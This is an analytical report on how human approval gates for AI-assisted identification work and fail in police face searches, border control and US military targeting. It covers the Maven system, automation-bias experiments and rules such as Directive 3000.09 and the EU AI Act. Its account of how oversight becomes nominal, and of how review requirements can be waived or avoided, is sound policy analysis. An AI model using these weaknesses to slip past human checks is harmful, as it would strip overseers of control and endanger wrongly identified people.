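# Human approval of AI-assisted identification in policing, security and defence: how it is designed and how it fails

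## What the software proposes and what the human approves

In AI-assisted identification, software proposes who someone is or what an object is, and a human decides whether to accept the proposal. Police forces use it to put names to faces in camera footage, border agencies to check travellers against lists of wanted people, and armed forces to pick out vehicles, ships and buildings that they may attack. Most of these procedures contain an approval gate, a point that the work cannot pass until a named person accepts the proposed identification. The software is often a decision support system, which gathers data and recommends identifications, priorities or actions but does not itself act.

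### A police face search

A face search starts with a probe image, such as a still from a shop's security camera. Software encodes the face as a template, a numerical description, and compares it with the templates of photographs on file. It then produces a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches for a human to review. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) explains in a report on UK police searches that two settings control the list: the number of top matches the system returns, and the threshold, the similarity score a photograph must reach to be included.

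If the person in the probe image has no photograph in the database, an accurate system should return nothing above the threshold. But investigators may set the threshold very low to avoid missing anyone. Patrick Grother, who has long run the face recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows an investigative search in his lecture slides with a threshold of zero and top six scores running from 3.142 down to 0.198. At that setting, someone always heads the list, even if the right person is not in the database. The scores are also not probabilities, since the highest exceeds 1. A reviewer can take a system's stated confidence literally only if the system is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that results given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Grother contrasts the investigative search with "lights out" use, in which the system accepts a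 result as correct without human review.

A one-to-one comparison checks whether two images show the same person, as a passport gate at an airport does. A database search, or one-to-many comparison, looks through perhaps millions of stored faces for those most like the probe, so a wrong candidate near the top of the list is likely to be somebody who resembles the person sought. Human reviewers do both kinds of comparison. In Los Angeles County, the sheriff's department policy *Investigative Searches* allows only trained facial reviewers to run an investigative search, and their qualification covers both.

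Under the New York City Police Department (NYPD) *Patrol Guide* (2020), a specialist in the facial identification section first decides whether the submitted image is good enough to search with. If it is not, the specialist sends back a rejection report and the detective on the case may submit other images. If it is, the specialist runs the search, compares the resulting candidates with the submitted image by eye, and makes a detailed background check on any possible match. A colleague then reviews the candidate, and a supervisor conducts a final review and approves it "if appropriate". The NYPD's current policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), keeps human review of possible candidates. Officers at INTERPOL, the international police organisation, also examine the images by hand. According to INTERPOL's *Facial Recognition*, they may conclude that there is a potential candidate, that there is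 none, or that the comparison is inconclusive.

The software gives the detective a lead. The NYPD states that a possible match does not establish cause to arrest anyone or to obtain a search warrant. The Federal Bureau of Investigation's photo system returns between two and 50 candidates to the state and local agencies that query it, according to government auditors cited by Security Magazine. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* that such a search does not amount to a positive identification until a trained officer has compared the results. The Justice Department advises police to review the top candidates before focusing on one, and never to make the result the sole basis for identification or probable cause. Under the Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Privacy Policy* (2022), staff attach a notice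 to every result stating, partly in capital letters, that it is not a positive identification.

The detective therefore has to find independent corroboration, meaning evidence for the identification that does not derive from the AI output or from the record that produced it. A phone record that places the suspect at the scene would count, but a second look at the same custody photograph would not. The specialist unit thus decides whether two faces look enough alike to pass on a name, and the detective separately decides whether there is reason to act against that person. Despite a warning label, a detective can still treat the unit's answer as if it settled both questions.

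In live face recognition, a camera scans passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist, the stored set of people (or, for number-plate cameras, vehicles) that the police are looking for. When a score passes the threshold, the system raises an alert, and an officer nearby decides whether to stop the person. The false alert rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system flags. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, can be low even when the false alert rate is tiny, because almost nobody who walks past the camera is on the watchlist.

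### Military target development

The US armed forces follow a written doctrine for choosing what to attack, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). It defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that commanders consider for possible engagement or other action. NATO's *AJP 3.9* has a broader definition, covering any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a capability, and the United States has entered a reservation to it. Because the American definition emphasizes function, an analyst has to show what the enemy does with a building as well as what kind of building it is.

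A decision support system may now be the first to flag an entity in data from satellites, drones, intercepted communications and older intelligence records. Once staff nominate that entity for target development, analysts open an electronic target folder, which holds the intelligence, operational and legal information about it. When the folder meets the command's quality standards, the entity goes onto a candidate target list.

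The joint force commander (the officer in charge of all the services' forces in an operation) can then ask intelligence agencies to vet the candidate when there is a high risk that analysts have mischaracterised it or that it has both military and civilian uses. The Joint Chiefs keep vetting optional because they think vetting every target would strain the agencies and take attention away from the risky ones. An agency's doubts do not bind the commander. The doctrine describes vetting as a way to clarify the risk and uncertainty about a target, and expressly not as a way to share in the risk of striking it.

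A board then validates the candidate target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when the military may use force). The staff judge advocate, the command's senior military lawyer, advises on these checks. The command also keeps a no-strike list of protected objects such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. Planners choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, and refer certain sensitive targets to the defence secretary or the president. Finally, the joint force commander approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list. Targets of opportunity, which turn up during current operations (usually within the same 24 hours), go through a faster version of the process that the doctrine calls dynamic targeting.

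Several people therefore review a target, but few of them review the identification. Validation checks the target against the commander's criteria and the law. Both validation and the civilian harm estimate depend on the folder describing the target correctly. Vetting is the step in which an outside body checks that description, and a commander may omit it.

### Detection, classification and identification

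"The system identified the target" can mean at least three things. The system may have detected that something is there, classified what kind of thing it is, or identified which individual or object it is or what it is used for.

| | Detection | Classification | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | There is a face in the crowd | It is the face of an adult man | It is the man named in a particular warrant |
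| Vehicle | Something is moving on the road | It is a truck | It is the truck with a given number plate, or the truck that delivers rockets |
| Building | A structure has appeared in a satellite image | It is a warehouse | It is the warehouse where the enemy stores ammunition |

An analyst can often settle the first two columns from an image, but rarely the third for a building. A photograph of a roof does not show what is under it, so the analyst needs other sources.

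Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates how easily the levels can blur. Airwars, which records civilian harm from air strikes, wrote this simplified, fictional story to warn against military AI, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen. In the story, algorithms flag unusual activity at twelve sites, including a disused community centre with unmarked trucks coming and going. A mobile phone enters the area, and telecoms records link it to a 30-year-old man called Christo. A scoring system rates him seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, the threshold at which the software counts a person as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating. Later, a drone's software recognises trucks, large boxes or crates, and, from size and gait, "military-aged males". The analyst concludes that the crates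 hold materiel from recent attacks and recommends a strike.

The software in the story may well have been right about the trucks and the crates, but no sensor showed what was in the crates. The strike depended on an identification that the analyst had inferred, and the correct classifications before it made that inference look better supported than it was.

### The systems now in use

The Maven Smart System, an American platform built by the software company Palantir, is the largest system of this kind about which much is public. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects and people in surveillance footage. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), the present system also puts many data feeds on one shared map, tracks targets, recommends available weapons and cuts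 the time between sensing and shooting from hours to minutes or less. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it publicly in March 2026. A user makes a few clicks on an object and "magically, it becomes a detection". The detection moves into a workflow, and the system then proposes courses of action, including which asset should strike. Other AI tools are used alongside it. Sources familiar with US operations told CNN that Anthropic's language model Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets in the war with Iran (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

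Maven's official status needs a little care. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, signed a memo to make it a programme of record, which means a programme with its own line in the defence budget. Many accounts date the status from that day. But the memo, as DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) describes it, ordered a transition that officials were to finish by the end of September, and Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, was still describing the transition as an instruction on 22 September. (A related Maven programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had gained the status in 2023, according to Palantir.)

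Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command, the regional and functional headquarters that run operations, was already using Maven in March. Harper gives about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, and quotes Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets struck with Maven's help in 38 days of the Iran campaign. In October the Marine Corps opened access to all its commands, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). One former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the thing to watch is whether forces begin targeting directly from the platform, which until now has generated targets and passed them to humans for review.

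### In the loop, on the loop, and too ready to agree

A human in the loop has to act before the system's output takes effect, so any approval gate puts a human in the loop. A human on the loop supervises a process that runs by itself, and steps in only to stop or correct it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example of supervision. When a US Navy F/A-18 takes off from a carrier, the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle while the pilot watches, hands off the control stick. Manual correction at that moment makes a crash more likely.

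The two arrangements are easy to tell apart in a written procedure but harder to tell apart in practice. A reviewer who has hundreds of proposals to clear in a shift, and who approves each one unless something looks odd, is in effect supervising the software, even if the procedure requires a person to approve every proposal. Kahn argues that the phrase "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security, because putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk. She wants militaries to put their effort into testing, training and doctrine.

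She is mainly concerned with automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s in research on automated aids and airline cockpits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a face examiner accepts the wrong candidate because the software ranked him first. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a guard lets a wanted man walk by because the camera did not flag him. Human approval is exposed mostly to errors of commission. It cannot prevent errors of omission, because the approver never sees what the software missed.

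Complacency, a related idea that also comes from aviation, means watching a usually reliable system less closely than one should, and so noticing its failures late or not at all. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviewing the research in 2010, treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where people direct their attention, so on their view neither is simply laziness.

People also sometimes reject automated advice that is better than their own judgement. This is called algorithm aversion, a name that comes from later experiments on forecasting by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Navy's AEGIS combat system, where a bias against the automation did harm, with the Army's Patriot missile system, where operators followed incorrect directions from the machine. They attribute much of the difference to the two services' training and procedures.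 They also describe a case without AI, in which the British Post Office's faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the system was broken. In experiments, how often reviewers follow wrong advice varies a great deal with the task.

### What the approval is for

Organisations that require human approval usually want it to correct the software's errors. The reviewer is supposed to notice when the software has proposed the wrong face or building and reject the proposal. The measure of success is the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who approves everything has a catch rate of zero, even if they document each approval carefully.

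They also want a legal judgement. Even if the identification is correct, the police may not have grounds to arrest the man, or the expected harm to civilians may rule out an attack on the ammunition store. Deciding this requires someone who knows the law and the circumstances. Experts who spoke to CNN said that militaries should never let a machine decide how much civilian harm is acceptable.

They also want a person who is accountable for the decision afterwards. In a statement that Lyngaas quotes, the Pentagon says that the operator of an AI tool and the operator's commanders must answer for whether its use is lawful, and that the software cannot.

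An approval can supply legal judgment and an accountable person without correcting a mistaken identification. Suppose a commander signs an order to strike a building that the target folder describes as an ammunition store, after a lawyer has correctly weighed the likely civilian harm against the military value of destroying the ammunition. If the building is in fact a clinic, the commander is accountable and the legal reasoning was sound for an ammunition store, but nobody has caught the error. People can also catch errors without supplying legal authority or accountability. A face examiner may be excellent at rejecting wrong candidates but have no authority to say whether the police may arrest the right one. A panel of unnamed analysts might catch many errors but leave nobody to answer for those it missed.

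Accountability is the easiest of the three to provide because it takes only a name and a rule, which makes it tempting to treat a signature as proof of the other two. In the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) argues that a person who sees only a final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising meaningful independent judgement. Hudson is right about error correction, because such a person has nothing to check the proposal against, but that person can still be accountable for the decision.

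Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that investigators of the strike that hit an Iranian school in February 2026 would have to consider whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system behind it. If it was reasonable, a commander could have approved a wrong identification without breaking any rule.

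## What the rules require of the person who approves

Whether a commander who approves a wrong identification has broken a rule depends on what the rules require of the approver. Most require a person to take part in the decision, but few specify what that person has to look at, and none of the main ones sets a minimum share of wrong identifications that the person must catch.

### US weapons policy

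The central American text is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This duty concerns design, so a weapon can satisfy it even if the operator exercises no judgement on a given occasion. A separate clause requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

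The directive does not define an appropriate level of human judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both criticised the drafters for carrying the phrase over from 2012 without clarifying it. The US government had already argued in a 2018 paper for UN negotiators that no single level suits every weapon and every situation. That is reasonable, but it leaves an operator with no way to tell whether a three-minute review was enough.

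The requirements for the operator's screen are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, see the system's status, and find clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The relevant personnel must also be able to audit and explain the technology and data sources. No clause requires the screen to show the software's confidence level, the age of its images, or what else the object might be.

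It is less clear whether any of this applies to a decision support system such as Maven. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. Software in a semi-autonomous system may identify potential targets, point them out to the operator and rank the selected ones, provided the operator keeps control of the selection. Three senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, so human approval of each target keeps a weapon out of this review.

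Software that only makes recommendations may fall outside the directive, which excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon's dictionary counts a weapon's related equipment as part of the weapon system, so a lawyer could argue that targeting software connected to a launcher is covered. But *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right would require a new definition, which suggests that the present one does not clearly cover it. The directive does require developers to test AI that they build into a weapon system, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is too broad in reporting that it does not cover the use or testing of AI. The directive binds only the Defense Department, and Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic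 notes that the CIA, police forces and border agencies are outside it.

The directive focuses mainly on "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This definition fits a missile that veers off towards the wrong ship better than it fits a mistaken identification. In the case of the clinic mistaken for an ammunition store, the weapon hits the building that the commander meant to strike.

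### The revisions of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, issued a strategy to speed up AI adoption. It states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an instruction of the same date on which uses of their models AI vendors must accept, which the strategy calls "any lawful use". This requirement sets no procedure for reviewing an identification, but a supplier that accepts it in a contract could not insist on human review where the law does not require it.

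In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June, President Trump then ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping the use of AI within constitutional and privacy law. It also rescinds the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. The update was due by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

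Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to ask what would offset the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. His letter shows what Congress feared, but not what the Pentagon is drafting. Arizona's other senator, Mark Kelly, added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The House committee's version directs the Pentagon to update its policy but leaves it more discretion, and in July the Arms Control Association thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass Congress. Opinions also differ on how much needs rewriting. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing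 definitions over starting again.

The military also revised its targeting doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg News reviewed the April text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as keeping a human in the loop. It also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop, and adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same reporting, says the doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. The new chapter does not authorise anyone to remove an approval gate today, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human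 is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### International texts on military AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, contains the provision that deals most directly with automation bias in the military. States that endorse it undertake to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits, make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision support systems as well as weapons, so it clearly applies to an analyst using Maven, whereas the directive may not. However, it is not legally binding, and a state can satisfy the provision by running a course without checking whether trainees go on to reject more wrong targets.

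A UN group of governmental experts has been negotiating on autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The May 2025 version of the chair's draft, known as the rolling text, requires human judgement and control appropriate to the context, and includes limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation. But it describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. A system falls outside that description if a person approves every target, however hastily. The group works by consensus, so this wording is provisional, and its mandate leads up to the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

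The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, called in 2021 for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that apply force to people. It would allow others only with effective human supervision and limits on targets, time, place and scale. The ICRC treats decision-support systems separately. In its 2024 report on the challenges facing the law of war, it accepts that they may help commanders gather information, but maintains that humans must make the legal judgements and that software may only support them. It also worries that a commander who receives proposals faster than staff can verify them has little chance to make those judgements. It sets no minimum time for verification, and its positions do not bind states.

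### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is more specific than any of the military texts, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force takes over a tool built for an army, the Act applies to that use.

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, a category that includes remote biometric identification, meaning the identification of people from a distance by comparing their biometric data with a database. Both live face recognition and a later search with a camera still count. A passport gate that only confirms a traveller's claimed identity does not, and neither does a number-plate reader, because a number plate is not biometric. The provider, the company that develops the system, must make it possible for the people overseeing it to:

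- understand its capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Under the two-person requirement in Article 14(5), a deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's explanatory recitals allow the system's operator to be one of the two, and suggest that it could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. The article does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer, which affects whether a second reviewer helps.

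The EU AI Act's two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the fields in which a false match is most likely to end in an arrest or a refusal at the border. A government can therefore pass a law exempting the authorities for which the requirement matters most, and the Act does not require a substitute check.

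Article 26(10) regulates police searches of recorded images. Police who use such a system in a targeted search for a suspect or a convicted person must get authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They may apply before the search or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, which seems to cover a typical first search with a still from a shop's camera. Police may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the system's output, and they must document each use in the police file. The judge or authority reviews whether the search is justified but does not check the match, because there is usually no candidate to examine.

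Since February 2025, Article 5 has restricted live face recognition by police in public places to purposes such as finding abduction victims, averting a terrorist attack or locating suspects in listed serious crimes, normally with prior authorisation. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 14(5) and 26(10) therefore do not apply yet.

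### British and American rules for police and border agencies

Britain has no Act of Parliament specifically on live facial recognition. Police in England and Wales use it under their common-law powers, within limits set by data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held in *Bridges* that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, has since published national guidance. An officer of at least superintendent rank normally authorises each deployment in writing, and after an alert an officer decides whether to approach the person. The guidance does not require a second officer to confirm a match. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a dedicated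 legal framework.

Several American states bar police from relying on a face match alone. In Washington State a match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion that police need for an arrest. The state also requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal effects, by one or more trained people who have the authority to change the decision. Alabama and Colorado have similar sole-basis rules. Maryland requires the supporting evidence to be independently obtained, which is stricter, because a witness who picks the suspect out of a photo line-up that police assembled from the match is not clearly independent of it. (Detroit's police accepted limits on such line-ups in a 2024 court settlement.)

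Virginia bars police from including a facial recognition match in the sworn statement they submit to obtain a warrant, but allows a defendant to use a match as evidence of innocence. Police therefore have to establish probable cause with other evidence. However, a judge who reads the statement may never learn that the investigation began with a face search, and so may not think to ask whether the search led to that evidence.

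US border agencies are part of the Department of Homeland Security, whose Directive 139-08 bars them from making arrests, searches or seizures solely on the basis of AI output. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a revision now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement of the directive, including its prohibitions, as long as the exception is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. The officer must document the reasons. The revision also limits mandatory human oversight to "high impact" uses, in which the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. An agency that treats a face match only as a lead could argue that the match is not a principal basis for its decision and therefore doesn't require human oversight.

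| Rule | Who approves | How many people | What they must be shown | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Commander or trained operator | No number set | System status, and which actions are the operator's | Data sources open to audit; no record required for each target |
| Political Declaration | Trained personnel | No number set | Nothing specific | Auditable design documents |
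| EU AI Act, face identification | Competent, trained people with authority | Two, unless the law exempts police or border agencies | What they need to interpret the output and know its limits | Time of use, database searched, matched image, names of the verifiers |
| UK guidance on live facial recognition | Superintendent for the deployment, an officer for each alert | One per alert | The alert | Written authorisation of the deployment |
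| Washington State | Trained reviewer with authority to change the decision | One or more | Nothing specific | Enough about each use for an audit |

### Whether people can do what the rules require

All of these rules assume that a suitable person in the right position will notice when the software is wrong. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He sorted 41 policies into three groups. Some forbid wholly automated decisions, but an agency can get around this by having an official approve whatever the software recommends. Others require that officials keep the discretion to override the software, but people often follow its wrong advice and reject its good advice. The most demanding call for meaningful oversight through explanations and training, but Green finds little evidence that these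 reliably solve the problem.

He concludes from this that oversight duties do harm as well as failing to help. They give the public a false sense of security about a flawed system, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt one. They also shift blame to the employee who clicked "approve" and away from the officials who chose the system and the company that sold it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised a related doubt about targeting, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

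It is hard to measure whether a rule has made a flawed system respectable, but Directive 3000.09 is a fairly clear example of the mechanism Green has in mind. It exempts a weapon from senior review if a human is in charge of target selection, whether or not there is evidence that the human catches errors. Green's conclusion is weaker where the agency would use the software anyway. An examiner who rejects a third of the wrong candidates is then better than no examiner, and abolishing the duty would only remove a partial safeguard. The conclusion therefore depends largely on whether agencies would give up the software if they could not point to a human check. In defence at least, the drive for adoption in 2026 suggests that they would not.

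Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's clause on automation bias is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They find that it puts the duty only on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions, although the deployer also affects how readily people over-rely on a system, through workload, staffing and training. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained and supported people but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the clause together with Article 26(2), so that deployers share the duty.

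They also warn that a provider may treat the duty as a matter of notification, met by a sentence in the manual telling examiners that people tend to over-trust software. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They think a provider therefore has to show that its measures work, so a warning that does not change the catch rate would not comply.

Proving a breach would be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong approval does not establish bias, since two very similar faces can also deceive a careful examiner. A regulator would need to study many decisions or run an experiment that recreates the working conditions, which would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to rest mainly on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers were told and time stamps showing how long they spent on each decision. It may also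 be unclear what the unbiased decision would have been. Their example is hiring, where people disagree about what counts as fair. This problem is less serious for identification, because a match is either right or wrong, and an alibi or a fingerprint may later show which.

Laux and Ruschemeier would improve oversight by having the technical standards that will accompany the Act refer to current research on automation bias, so that the duty changes as the evidence does. The standards could include a checklist of known causes and remedies. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best measure, but they doubt that legislators will impose the cost on every high-risk system. They also note that examiners who are too suspicious will reject correct matches, so a provider that pushes examiners towards distrust can comply with the clause and still make their decisions worse.

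Other defenders of human oversight focus on the conditions it needs to work. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. A tired examiner who cannot see the original photograph fails at least two of these conditions. Laux argued in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that institutions should be designed on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows safeguards from democratic government, such as collective decisions, limited terms and a duty to give reasons.

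These proposals are closer to Green's than they look. He too would let agencies use algorithms with human oversight, if they first produced evidence that their form of oversight works and then won democratic approval. The main difference is that Green would keep the system out of use until the evidence exists, while a standard that tracks the research lets the agency deploy it and improve the oversight later. Green's position is stronger for an arrest or an air strike, because people who are wrongly identified are harmed while the agency is still finding out whether its oversight works.

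Before the US military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires officials to verify that the weapon's interfaces, training and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. The directive does not extend that check to semi-autonomous weapons, in which a person approves each target.

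## How often people follow wrong advice: the experiments

Testing whether reviewers catch errors requires giving them wrong proposals and counting how many they reject. Researchers have tried versions of this with pictures of aircraft, a simulated drone mission and a replica of military targeting software. They measured different things, so findings that seem to conflict can both be true. In one pair of experiments, people usually changed their answer when a robot that gave random answers disagreed with them. In another, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from human officers.

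### Two error rates

In most of these experiments, a participant gives an answer, receives advice and then answers again. The researcher knows the right answer and controls the advice, and so can measure two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance is how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice, and under-reliance is how often they keep a wrong answer after right advice.

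The invented figures below show why a study needs both. Each of four reviewers has 200 cases in which the advice contradicts their first answer. The first answer is right in 100 of these cases, and the advice is right in the other 100.

| Reviewer | Switches after wrong advice (of 100) | Switches after right advice (of 100) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right answers at the end (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
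| Ana | 80 | 80 | 80% | 20% | 100 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 10% | 90% | 100 |
| Carla | 10 | 80 | 10% | 20% | 170 |
| David | 45 | 45 | 45% | 55% | 100 |

Ana accepts most advice and Ben hardly any. Without advice, each of the four would have had 100 right answers, and only Carla does better with it. No single measure is enough to identify her, because she has the same over-reliance rate as Ben, the same under-reliance rate as Ana, and the same number of switches as David (90).

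Over-reliance is also not quite the reverse of the catch rate, which covers every wrong proposal, including those that repeat the reviewer's own mistake. If a face examiner would have picked the same wrong man as the software, approving the match is an error but doesn't count as over-reliance, because the examiner didn't switch from a different answer. At most approval gates, reviewers see the proposal before forming their own view. Experiments that make people commit to an answer first give them some protection that working reviewers lack, so the results may be too favourable.

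### Friend or enemy aircraft

The largest experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The task, which anyone can learn in a few minutes, was to decide whether an aircraft belonged to the participant's own country's military or to an enemy's, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

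After each answer, a "team member" usually offered an identification. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested and trained, and whether its advice was right.

Participants with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Participants who had failed every practice round switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. Participants followed a well-trained human more readily than a well-tested algorithm, but they preferred the algorithm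 when the adviser was still in training.

Despite the paper's title, these are rates of switching, and they count correcting a mistake the same as giving up a right answer. The people at the 25% peak were the easiest to influence, but that does not prove that they relied on the algorithm too much. In a smaller analysis in the appendix, of participants who had done badly when practising, around half of the switches that followed AI advice were improvements among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with a lot. This suggests that people who know more about AI are better at telling its good advice from its bad. But few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 got full marks on both of the survey's questions about it.

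Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. This time they looked at whether the advice was right, using only the AI's advice and only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the visible features against a guide.

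Cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8% of the rounds with wrong advice, and the young members of the public in about 18%. These figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. (The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are the same kind of error as a share of all the rounds, including those in which the advice was right.)

The paper's other main finding is that both groups rejected right advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. It puts algorithm aversion at 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. But Kahn and colleagues appear to have included people who didn't reject the advice. They treat participants as following the advice only if they switch to it. The public played 3,510 of the easier rounds, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 1,580 of the easier rounds should have included it. The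 published percentages are shares of 1,592 rounds, so the total seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, someone who was right, learned that the AI agreed and kept their answer was counted as averse to algorithms.

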